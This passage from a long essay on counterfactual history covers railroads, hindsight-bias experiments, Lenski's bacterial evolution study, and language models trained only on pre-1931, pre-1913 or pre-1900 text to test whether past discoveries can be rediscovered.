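Much of the difference comes from what each study allows to change. Fogel assumed that the same goods would move between the same places. Hornbeck and Rotemberg let firms and the population grow, and much of their 25% comes from a larger population, so the loss per person would have been smaller. Their method has its own weakness, because it uses differences between counties to predict an America without railroads, which nobody has observed.

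Fogel was right that a technology can be widely used without being indispensable. But his 4.7% figure probably greatly understates the railroads' total effect.

### When history returns to its old course

Even a large change may not last. A *second-order counterfactual* is a later development that returns history to its old course after the original change. Lebow takes an example from the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker. With better weather or different decisions by its commanders, the Spanish Armada might have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England. But the next Spanish king, Philip III, was much less capable than his father and would have struggled to hold an overextended empire, so Martin and Parker think England would soon have regained its independence.

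In the history of technology, the usual second-order counterfactual is that another inventor would have stepped in. If the railway engineer George Stephenson had died young, other British engineers already building locomotives would probably have continued. So Fogel had to remove the railroads themselves from his counterfactual, not just one of their builders.

Second-order counterfactuals are easy to abuse. Someone who believes an outcome was inevitable can always suppose that something would have brought it about in the end, and Lebow reports that the international relations specialists most attached to general theories were the most likely to argue this way. The claim that history would have returned to its old course should therefore pass the same tests as the claim about the original change. For an invention, that means saying who else would have made it, what they still lacked and roughly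 how long they would have needed.

Peter Bowler's claim that biologists without Darwin would have favoured goal-directed theories of evolution depends on a judgment of this kind. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), he imagines that Darwin drowned during the voyage of the *Beagle*. Bowler argues that Alfred Russel Wallace, who wrote to Darwin about his own theory of natural selection in 1858, had a different version of the theory and could not have had the same impact alone. In Bowler's scenario, theories in which animals pass on traits acquired during life would also have done well, and natural selection would have become important only after the rise of genetics in the early twentieth century. Biology would still have come fairly close to its present state, by a different route.

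Bowler's change is small and plausible, and there is good evidence for what he says would follow. The rival theories were popular in the late nineteenth century even though biologists had read Darwin, so it's reasonable to think they would have done at least as well without him. The argument is weakest on Wallace, because if he had spent the 1860s gathering evidence and winning allies, the delay might have been a decade or two instead of half a century.

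Steven French demands genuine historical possibilities, so historians need a way to recognise them. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) counts an alternative as historically possible if nothing we know about that time and place rules it out. Julius Caesar could not have worn a watch, for example, because what we know about ancient Rome rules it out, even though no law of physics does. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could have survived the attempt on his life in 1914, since many such attempts fail. By this standard, Darwin could have drowned, and Cushing's early version of Bohm's theory was also possible.

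This rule oddly implies that more was possible in periods we know less about. The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a much stricter rule, which allows only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Lebow objects that this would exclude accidents. It would also exclude inventions that people could have made but never thought of, which are some of the most interesting cases in the history of technology.

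### Three places for chance

In *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), the economic historian Joel Mokyr separates three questions about any technique. Would people have learned enough about nature to make it possible? If they had, would anyone have proposed it? And if someone had, would people have chosen to use it?

The telegraph shows how much depends on the first question. Around 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that an electric current moved a compass needle. Mokyr thinks the electromagnetic telegraph was close to inevitable after that. Without Ørsted's discovery, inventors could have kept trying to build telegraphs that used the chemical effects of a current, as some still were in the 1840s.

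Without batteries, neither kind of electric telegraph would have worked. But France already had the semaphore, a chain of stations that passed on visible signals. At its peak the network covered 5,000 miles, and in good conditions a signal could travel from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, compared with two days for a messenger on horseback. The semaphore is a convincing alternative because it existed, so we don't have to guess how well it would have worked. But it was much slower for long messages. In 1820, a message of 100 signals took 95 minutes to get from Paris to Bordeaux.

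The second question matters when people have the means to make something but nobody thinks of it. Mokyr's examples include the wheelbarrow and barbed wire, which people adopted enthusiastically once they saw them.

Chance can also affect which techniques people choose. Electric cars are a better example of this than radio. Mokyr wrote in 2001 that people usually dismissed electric cars as something that never could have succeeded, and millions of people now drive them. In the case of radio, engineers had three ways of producing continuous waves by the end of the First World War: the electric arc, the high-frequency alternator and the vacuum tube. Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why radio could not have developed from the arc or the alternator, but that seems doubtful because vacuum tubes could also amplify weak signals.

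Mokyr also expresses the role of knowledge as a probability:

P(technique) = P(technique | knowledge) × P(knowledge) + P(technique | no knowledge) × P(no knowledge)

P(technique | knowledge) is the chance that people develop the technique if they have the relevant knowledge. The last part of the formula allows for lucky finds, such as the use of cinchona bark against malaria long before anybody knew why it worked. Suppose people have a 30% chance of acquiring the knowledge, and the technique has a 90% chance of appearing if they do and a 2% chance if they don't. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7, or about 28%. As with the electric lamp, the answer depends on the starting date. It is 28% before people acquire the knowledge and 90% afterwards.

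Multiples, cases in which several inventors independently make the same thing, are mostly evidence that the invention was likely given the knowledge those inventors shared. They don't show that people were likely to acquire that knowledge.

### Why one success proves little

Nobody knows how to estimate how likely something as large as modern science or the Industrial Revolution was, because each happened first in only one place. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts raised this problem in a 1977 article on why England industrialised before France. Many historians had looked for advantages that England had and France lacked. Crafts argued that if chance affected when and where people made the key inventions, England could have come first even if France had been equally or more likely to do so. England's success is a single case, so it doesn't show that England had the best chance.

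England coming first is still some evidence that it was the favourite. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that England had a 60% chance of coming first and France 40%, or the other way round. After England comes first, we should be 60% confident that it was the favourite. To be 95% confident, we would need to see England win eight independent races in a row.

Mokyr reports that the historian David Landes disagreed with views like this and insisted that major events in economic history have deep causes. The two positions are partly compatible, because deep causes could explain why some part of western Europe industrialised at about that time, while chance could have decided which country did so first.

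A better objection is that the Industrial Revolution involved dozens of important inventions. If British inventors made most of them, that is more evidence than a single draw would provide. But it's much less evidence than dozens of independent draws would provide, because a country with a growing cotton industry has more mechanics, more investors and more reasons to invent the next machine. As in Arthur's model, a lucky start could have produced a long run of successes.

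The same problem affects any theory built on one success. Before it industrialised, eighteenth-century England had cheap coal, high wages, a strong Parliament and a taste for tea, and we can't tell from its success alone which of these mattered. We have to look for places that had the supposed cause and did not industrialise, or that industrialised without it. Comparing regions within England can also help. Later industrialisers are less useful because they could copy British machines, and copying a machine may require quite different conditions from inventing it.

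Mokyr's own view that humanity would probably never have had antibiotics or computers without the West also depends on a single case. He may be right, but European science and technology spread around the world before anyone could see what China would have developed without them.

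## How much does knowing the outcome distort judgments about the past?

Anyone who asks how likely the telephone was in 1875 already knows that it was invented. Psychologists have tried to measure how much such knowledge distorts judgment. The best-known experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

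Fischhoff randomly divided the readers into five groups of about 20. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that stated one of four possible endings as fact, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. The table gives the averages for English-speaking readers.

| Ending | Readers who saw no ending | Readers who saw this ending |
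|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British actually won, but the false endings had a similar effect. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, readers who saw an ending gave it a higher average probability than readers who saw none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

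Readers also disagreed about which facts had mattered. In a Hebrew-speaking group, those who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

### When an outcome should change your mind

The readers weren't necessarily wrong to raise their estimates, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets two red and two blue, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw seems to be 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the urn probably holds more blue balls than we thought.

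We can work out how much to change the estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, the estimated chance of blue is

(blue draws + 1) / (all draws + 2).

Suppose an urn contains an unknown proportion of blue balls, with every proportion equally likely at the start. Balls are drawn one at a time and put back, and two of the first four are blue. The estimated chance of drawing a blue ball is then 3/6, or 50%. If the fifth ball is also blue, the estimate rises to 4/7, or 57%, which is now the best estimate of the chance that the fifth ball had of being blue. But 50% is still what someone should have said before that draw, and claiming that they should have said 57% would be hindsight bias.

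One outcome should change our estimate less when we already know a lot. If the first 100 draws had split evenly, another blue ball would raise the estimated chance of drawing blue from 50% to only 50.5%. With no earlier draws, a single blue ball would raise it from 50% to 67%.

Fischhoff found that reading an ending roughly doubled the odds that readers gave it, on average. A reader could defend a change that large if they thought the passage was almost useless for predicting the ending. The passage wasn't useless, and most readers should probably have changed their estimates less, but because the change can be defended, the first experiment alone is weak evidence that people make a mistake.

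Fischhoff's other two experiments are stronger evidence. In the second, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without knowing it, so nothing they learned from the ending could justify a higher answer. They still gave that ending an average of 9.2 points more than people who hadn't known it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know what had happened. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

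The effect was uneven. In the second experiment, students who read that the British had won gave that ending a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% given by people who read no ending. But 27 of the 32 comparisons in the two experiments went in the direction Fischhoff expected.

The third experiment most resembles asking whether telegraph experts should have seen the telephone coming, when we try to ignore what we know and imagine what they could have known. Fischhoff's students couldn't fully do this even for a war they had just read about for the first time.

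People can learn from outcomes and be biased by them at the same time. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people estimated some quantities and then learned true values from the same subject area. They remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new items. A forecaster may therefore learn something useful from the history of the telephone and still judge the people who doubted the telephone unfairly.

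### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) separates three effects that psychologists had often treated as one. In the simplest, people misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, people remembered higher probabilities than they had given.

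Historians can avoid hindsight bias by using forecasts written down at the time. Gray's dismissal of the talking telegraph in October 1875 is better evidence of what he expected than anything he could have remembered ten years later.

People may also come to see an outcome as inevitable, which is a belief about the world, or as foreseeable, which is a belief about what they or someone else could have known. An outcome can be one without the other. A hidden crack may make a bridge's collapse inevitable even if no inspector could have found the crack. Someone can believe that a telephone was bound to succeed in the 1870s without believing that Gray's financial backer was foolish to prefer the multiplex telegraph.

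Explanations seem to produce much of the feeling of inevitability. Roese and Vohs report that people show more hindsight bias when events make a better story. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias if people find a convincing explanation for it. This is a reason to be careful with popular histories of invention, which often have a surprising ending and a neat explanation.

How foreseeable people think an outcome was depends partly on how they want to see themselves. Bystanders often claim they saw a result coming, while people who might be blamed for a failure tend to say nobody could have predicted it. Recollections from investors who turned down a successful invention may therefore make its success look less foreseeable than it was.

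There is still little evidence that these three effects are separate, as Roese and Vohs acknowledge. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, found that participants knew afterwards that they had been unsure, so the popular name "knew-it-all-along effect" is an exaggeration.

### A small effect on average

In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

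Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, then about 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%.

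It isn't clear whether the bias is larger or smaller for the history of technology than in experiments. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. But participants in these experiments have usually just learned the outcome, whereas everyone who now judges the history of the telephone has grown up with telephones, which might make the bias much stronger.

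Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than the average in either meta-analysis. The database records the other two as failures. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. The combined effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12.

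The average of 0.60 and 0.12, weighted by the number of participants, is roughly 0.44, close to the figure from Guilbault and colleagues. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend on conditions that nobody has fully identified, so we can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points, from every judgment about the past.

### Scientific results that seem obvious afterwards

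*On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) comes closest to testing how people judge discoveries. In three experiments, people read about the design of scientific studies. Some also learned the results, while others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who learned the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce them again. According to FORRT, Chen and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 608 people and found an effect size of 0.40.

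These experiments measure how predictable people think an answer was once someone had asked the question and designed a study. A discovery also requires someone to think of the question. Readers who find a result obvious may overlook this step, so the experiments could understate how much hindsight distorts judgments about whole discoveries.

Slovic and Fischhoff also asked some people to explain how a study could have had the opposite result. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it, as Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) note in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. Psychologists call this technique *considering the opposite*. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis also showed less hindsight bias about the correct one.

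Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments, one with 112 online workers and the other with 166 psychology students. They suggest this may be because all the participants had to explain an alternative result before giving their ratings. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group that skipped this step, so the bias might have been small anyway.

Researchers may also be less prone to hindsight bias about their own work than people assume. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a survey by Blank and colleagues (2026) of 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, meaning they had recorded their plans before seeing the results. If hindsight bias were strong and preregistration protected against it, these scientists should have found their results less expected than the others did, but the two groups'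 answers barely differed. However, the scientists chose whether to preregister, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Considering the opposite can backfire when people have to come up with too many thoughts. In a study by Sanna and colleagues about the Gurkha war, people who had to list two thoughts about a different ending judged that ending more likely, but people who had to list ten judged it less likely. They apparently found it hard to think of ten and took this as a sign that the ending was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering only two or three alternatives.

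Imagining an alternative can also make the real outcome seem more inevitable if the alternative comes with a satisfying explanation. For example, if we say that Gray would have won the telephone business with a bolder backer, we also give a neat reason why he lost.

Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller overall in studies that tried to reduce it. They compared different studies, which may have used very different techniques, so this doesn't show that considering the opposite fails. But it suggests that we shouldn't expect too much from attempts to correct the bias.

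### Thirteen days in 1962

Roese and Vohs report mixed evidence on whether specialists do better than students. One meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but a later, larger one found no relation. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied experts on world politics and found that they could also make the opposite mistake.

The experts most attached to general theories tended to think that history would return to its old course. They were also more likely to reject *close-call counterfactuals*, which are claims that history nearly went another way. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious may think that the Cuban missile crisis was never likely to end in war. Rejecting such a claim may be hindsight bias, but it could also be a reasonable conclusion from a good theory.

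Tetlock and Lebow then asked experts how likely a peaceful ending had become by each day of the crisis. The answers form an *inevitability curve*, which rises towards 100% as the crisis nears its end. They also asked how likely it still was, on each day, that the crisis would end more violently. Those answers form an *impossibility curve*, which falls towards zero.

The two curves should add up to 100% on every date, because the crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently. When the experts judged the violent endings as a single group, the totals were only slightly above 100%. But when they split these endings into six narrower kinds, based on details such as whether the fighting spread beyond Cuba, and judged each kind separately, the totals were well over 100%.

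Suppose an expert thinks that peace had a 60% chance on a certain day. The expert then considers six kinds of violent ending and gives each a 12% chance, which seems modest. The six add up to 72%, so the chances of peace and violence total 132%.

The two questions can produce contradictory answers because they make people think about different evidence. Experts asked about peace think of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's reasons for caution, while those asked about a particular kind of war think of ways it could have started. Details make a war easier to imagine, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

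Experts can overcorrect for hindsight. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many of them. An expert who starts out overestimating the chance of peace may end up overestimating the chance of war, so a lower estimate for what actually happened isn't necessarily more accurate.

The expert's estimates add up to 132%, so at least one must be too high, but we can't tell from the total which to reduce. Scaling them all down to add up to 100% would give peace 45% and violence 55%, but that split depends on dividing up only the violent endings. If the expert had also judged several kinds of peaceful ending separately, the estimate for peace would probably have risen too.

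The same thing can happen with inventions. Bell could have run out of money, lost the patent, fallen ill or gone back to the multiplex telegraph. If we give each of these a probability, the telephone soon looks like a fluke. To judge fairly, we should put as much effort into imagining ways the telephone could have succeeded, including through people other than Bell.

### Whig history

Historians worried about hindsight long before psychologists measured it. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the English historian Herbert Butterfield criticised historians who told the past as a story of progress towards the present. The title refers to the Whigs, a British political party that these historians saw as the defenders of liberty. These historians tended to divide people into those who had helped progress and those who had hindered it.

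One of Butterfield's examples was the Reformation. Whig historians gave Protestants much of the credit for modern religious freedom. Butterfield replied that early Protestants had not wanted religious freedom any more than Catholics had, and that it came out of a long conflict between them that neither side had meant to end that way.

R. H. Tawney complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Fischhoff quotes this because his readers did something similar in judging which facts about the Gurkha war were relevant. A Whig history of the telephone would devote much space to Reis's early device and treat the multiplex telegraph, which Bell and Gray were both trying to invent, as a distraction.

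Butterfield wanted historians to study the past in detail and on its own terms, which should help them see what mattered to people at the time. But if Tetlock and Lebow are right, detail can also mislead them. A historian who spends years studying steam cars will know many ways they might have won, and may overestimate how close they came.

### The cases nobody wrote down

Hindsight bias distorts our judgment of the cases we know about. A historian without it could still be misled by *survivorship bias*, which comes from knowing about and studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded.

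Suppose experts dismissed 200 inventions, and 10 of them succeeded anyway. The experts were wrong 5% of the time. But if popular histories describe eight of the successes and only two of the failures, even a reader who judges those ten cases perfectly could think the experts were wrong 80% of the time.

Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* describes how people make this worse when they look for patterns. They tend to notice cases in which both the sign and the expected event occurred, such as rain after cloud-seeding, and pay less attention to seeding without rain or rain without seeding. History books encourage this habit because they mostly record what people did, not what they failed to do.

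Considering the opposite doesn't solve this problem. We can think carefully about how the telephone might have failed and still know nothing about the other devices that experts dismissed in the 1870s. Finding those means searching patents, company records and old technical journals for inventions most people have never heard of.

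## Can the history of discovery be rerun as an experiment?

Gould's replay of life's tape was a thought experiment, but Lenski's experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli* comes close to carrying it out. Lenski started the populations in February 1988 in flasks with a little glucose. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out.

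Much of what happened next was the same in all twelve populations. Over the first 20,000 generations, they came to grow roughly 70% faster than their ancestor, and their cells became larger. They also all lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that the flasks didn't contain. But only some populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate, after more than 30,000 generations.

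That one success had two possible explanations. The bacteria might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or they might have needed a more ordinary mutation that helped only bacteria already carrying certain earlier mutations. Lenski's frozen samples made it possible to test which explanation was right. If the first was, bacteria from generation 5,000 should have been as likely to evolve the ability as bacteria from generation 30,000.

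Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that they had found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples repeatedly produced citrate users, which suggests that some preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. Even then the final step was rare, so the population had needed luck as well as the earlier mutation.

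The answer also depends on the conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with plenty of citrate and little or nothing else to eat. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some after about a dozen generations. Citrate use looks close to inevitable for starving bacteria that have a supply of citrate, but it depends heavily on chance for bacteria that get fresh glucose every day.

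Nobody can return the world to its state in 1875 and let history run again. Music Lab reran a market for songs, but developing a science takes decades and thousands of people. As easier substitutes, researchers have tried teaching students an abandoned theory and training an AI model only on old text.

### A genetics course without Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel classified his peas as yellow or green and as round or wrinkled. After botanists rediscovered his work in 1900, the English zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that real peas did not fit such clear categories. In 1902 he published photographs of peas whose colours ran gradually from green to yellow. Weldon thought the effect of an inherited factor depended on the rest of the organism and its surroundings. He died in 1906 with a book on inheritance unfinished, and Gregory Radick has argued that genetics might have given genes a smaller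 role if Weldon had lived to publish it.

Annie Jamieson and Radick built an introductory course at the University of Leeds around Weldon's emphasis on the variability of traits and the role of development and environment in producing it. This material took the place that Mendel's peas have in a standard course. They measured how strongly students believed that genes determine traits, before and after teaching, and compared them with students on a standard course. They reported in 2017 that this belief weakened among students on the Weldonian course, while students on the standard course showed no change on average.

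Jamieson and Radick called the study exploratory. They did not assign students to the courses at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The teachers also drew on a century of genetics that Weldon never saw. The course is therefore decent evidence that today's genetics can be taught in another order, and that the order affects what students believe. It provides little evidence about what researchers who followed Weldon in 1906 would have discovered. An inevitabilist can point out that both courses taught compatible facts about the same genes.

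### Models that have not read the future

A better experiment would use scientists who knew everything in print in 1910 and nothing later. An ordinary language model can't substitute for them, because its training data includes modern textbooks. If it "predicts" relativity from the evidence of 1900, it may just be reproducing what was in that data. The same look-ahead bias could have affected Potter's estimates of when inventions became feasible.

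*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a model to pretend it lives in the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. A modern model playing a banker in 1910 might never mention the First World War but still recommend shares in steelmakers because of it.

A *period-bounded language model* avoids this, at least in principle, because its developers train it only on text written before a cutoff date. *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) points out that later knowledge can also enter through the tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into words and fragments. A tokenizer built from recent writing may already have a compact code for a term that was rare before the cutoff. Gebhart and Funk therefore built a new tokenizer for each of their yearly models, which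 run from 2013 to 2025.

Three models have much earlier cutoffs. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its training data was 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1900.

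To check a cutoff, researchers can measure how surprising later events are to the model. A language model gives a probability, *p*, to any piece of text, so they take a short description of an event and calculate

surprise = −log₂(*p*) / length of the description in bytes.

A byte is one letter or space in plain English text. If a 40-letter description has a probability of one in a million, it scores about 0.5 bits per byte. With a probability of one in a trillion, it scores about 1 bit per byte.

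Levine and colleagues applied this method to nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprise scores rose for events after its cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat for events from 1700 to the present.

These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work. They don't measure how foreseeable any event was, because a description full of new words, such as "television network", would score as surprising even if people had long expected something like it. A fairer test would compare two descriptions that differ only in the outcome. For example, a researcher could ask a model with a 1913 cutoff whether petrol or electric cars would dominate American roads by 1930. Like Fischhoff's readers who weren't told the ending,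 the model would have to judge without knowing the outcome.

### How the future leaks in

Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The table shows the share of events for which each model's conversational version gave correct information, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |
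| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence against leaks than it looks, because a model that can recall only an eighth of the events in its own period would probably also fail to recall much of what it had learned about later ones. Leaks may become easier to detect as the models improve.

Some leaks come from wrong dates. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913, whose later volumes had the first volume's date in the library's records. Leaks can also come from a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. Levine and colleagues found that an early version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the full version has learned some details of the Second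 World War and the division of Germany.

The obvious remedies can make things worse. Levine and colleagues found that training on error-filled scans from older software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Modern AI also often helps with the further training that the models need to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training one version of Talkie answered in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM, accepting only answers made from words in the historical source text, plus a short list of words like "the". Modern AI still helped to choose the examples.

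### What GPT-1900 made of the evidence

Hla tested whether a model with no knowledge of twentieth-century physics could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He described observations to it such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The energy of each electron depends on the colour of the light and not on its brightness, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets.

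*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature, reports that the model GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is recognisably close to Einstein's idea, but the model didn't develop it, and most of its attempts failed. It usually imitated the style of old physics books without connecting the observations to one another.

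Even the good answer is hard to interpret. If each of 200 answers had a 1% chance of containing a phrase that sounds like modern physics, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would contain such a phrase. Someone who knows that light comes in packets will notice that answer and pass over the others, but a physicist in 1900 wouldn't have known which one to keep.

Another problem is that modern knowledge can enter through the training. According to Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the base model "includes some post-1900 data", and Hla trained a cleaner version to avoid this. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern AI. The card also lists a last stage of reinforcement learning for "discovery". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for better answers, so if whoever sets the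 rewards knows the right theory, the rewards can lead the model towards it.

Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment. A physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable, which became a foundation of general relativity, his theory of gravity. Nobody had thought of the elevator in 1900, and thinking of it was a large part of the discovery, though including it seems obvious to anyone who knows the theory.

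### The Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a more formal version of such an experiment. In its fuller form, experts choose a historical breakthrough without telling the AI's developers which one. They give the system the knowledge available beforehand and a description of the problems scientists faced, worded to avoid hinting at the solution. If the system asks for an experiment whose result people could have obtained at the time, the experts supply that result. If the experiment wasn't feasible then, the system can design its own approach, and the experts have to carry it out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

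Letting a model run experiments is better than asking it to explain a list of facts, because choosing what to measure is part of science. The description of the problem is the hardest part to get right. Physicists in 1900 had dozens of puzzles, so a short list of the ones that led to relativity would be a hint. Experts on the period could write the description from journals of the time, without knowing which breakthrough the test is about. The description could also include problems that led nowhere.

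The pass mark also favours theories that match the ones history produced. A later form of Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory makes the same predictions as special relativity but keeps an absolute time. Judges would have to decide whether a system that produced it had passed. For a contingentist, the most interesting result would be a theory as successful as ours but not equivalent to it. Kidd thought contingentists lacked the resources to build one, but large teams of AI systems might eventually change that, so recording such a theory as a failure would discard the test's best evidence.

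Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a simpler version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a model on everything up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A complete archive would give the model Einstein's starting point, because he published the idea behind the elevator thought experiment in 1907 and returned to it in a paper of 1911. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations.

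In September 2026, 张 reported that several teams had tried to get models with early cutoffs to rediscover later science, but that the results still fell far short of an Einstein-like breakthrough.

### Can a language model make the jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models lack something that general relativity required. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses a division of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Induction* finds a general rule in many examples, *deduction* works out what follows from a rule, and *abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly getting good at deduction. His argument that these wouldn't have been enough runs as follows:

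1. Induction needs data that the existing theory gets wrong. Newton's theory of gravity had only one known failure, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers explained that with an undiscovered planet.
2. Deduction needs premises, and general relativity required new ones.
3. Einstein got the new premises by imagining what a falling person would feel. Words, by his own account, played no role in this kind of thinking.
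4. A language model has only words, so it can't do the same.

Zahavy accepts that language models can do one kind of abduction, which The Decoder describes as choosing the most likely cause from known candidates, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. He denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has put into words. For that, he proposes AI systems that can act inside a realistic simulation of the physical world and observe the results.

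The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on general relativity in the summer of 1915, and in November he was racing Einstein to the final equations. Once Einstein had shared his premises, someone else could nearly finish the work. Zahavy likewise thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915.

The last step of the argument is the weak one, because how Einstein reached an idea doesn't settle which other routes lead there. Physicists had already published very precise measurements showing that all bodies fall alike. Zahavy agrees that a model could plausibly notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, clashed with newer theories of fields. A model that had both facts might find the connection without ever imagining a fall, but it would take experiments to find out. General relativity is also a single,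 unusual case, and many discoveries began with data that plainly didn't fit existing theory.

The experimental evidence so far is mixed. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law, and it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. But in May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the proof introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the proof doesn't refute it, but the proof does weaken the idea that such systems can only rearrange what people have already written.

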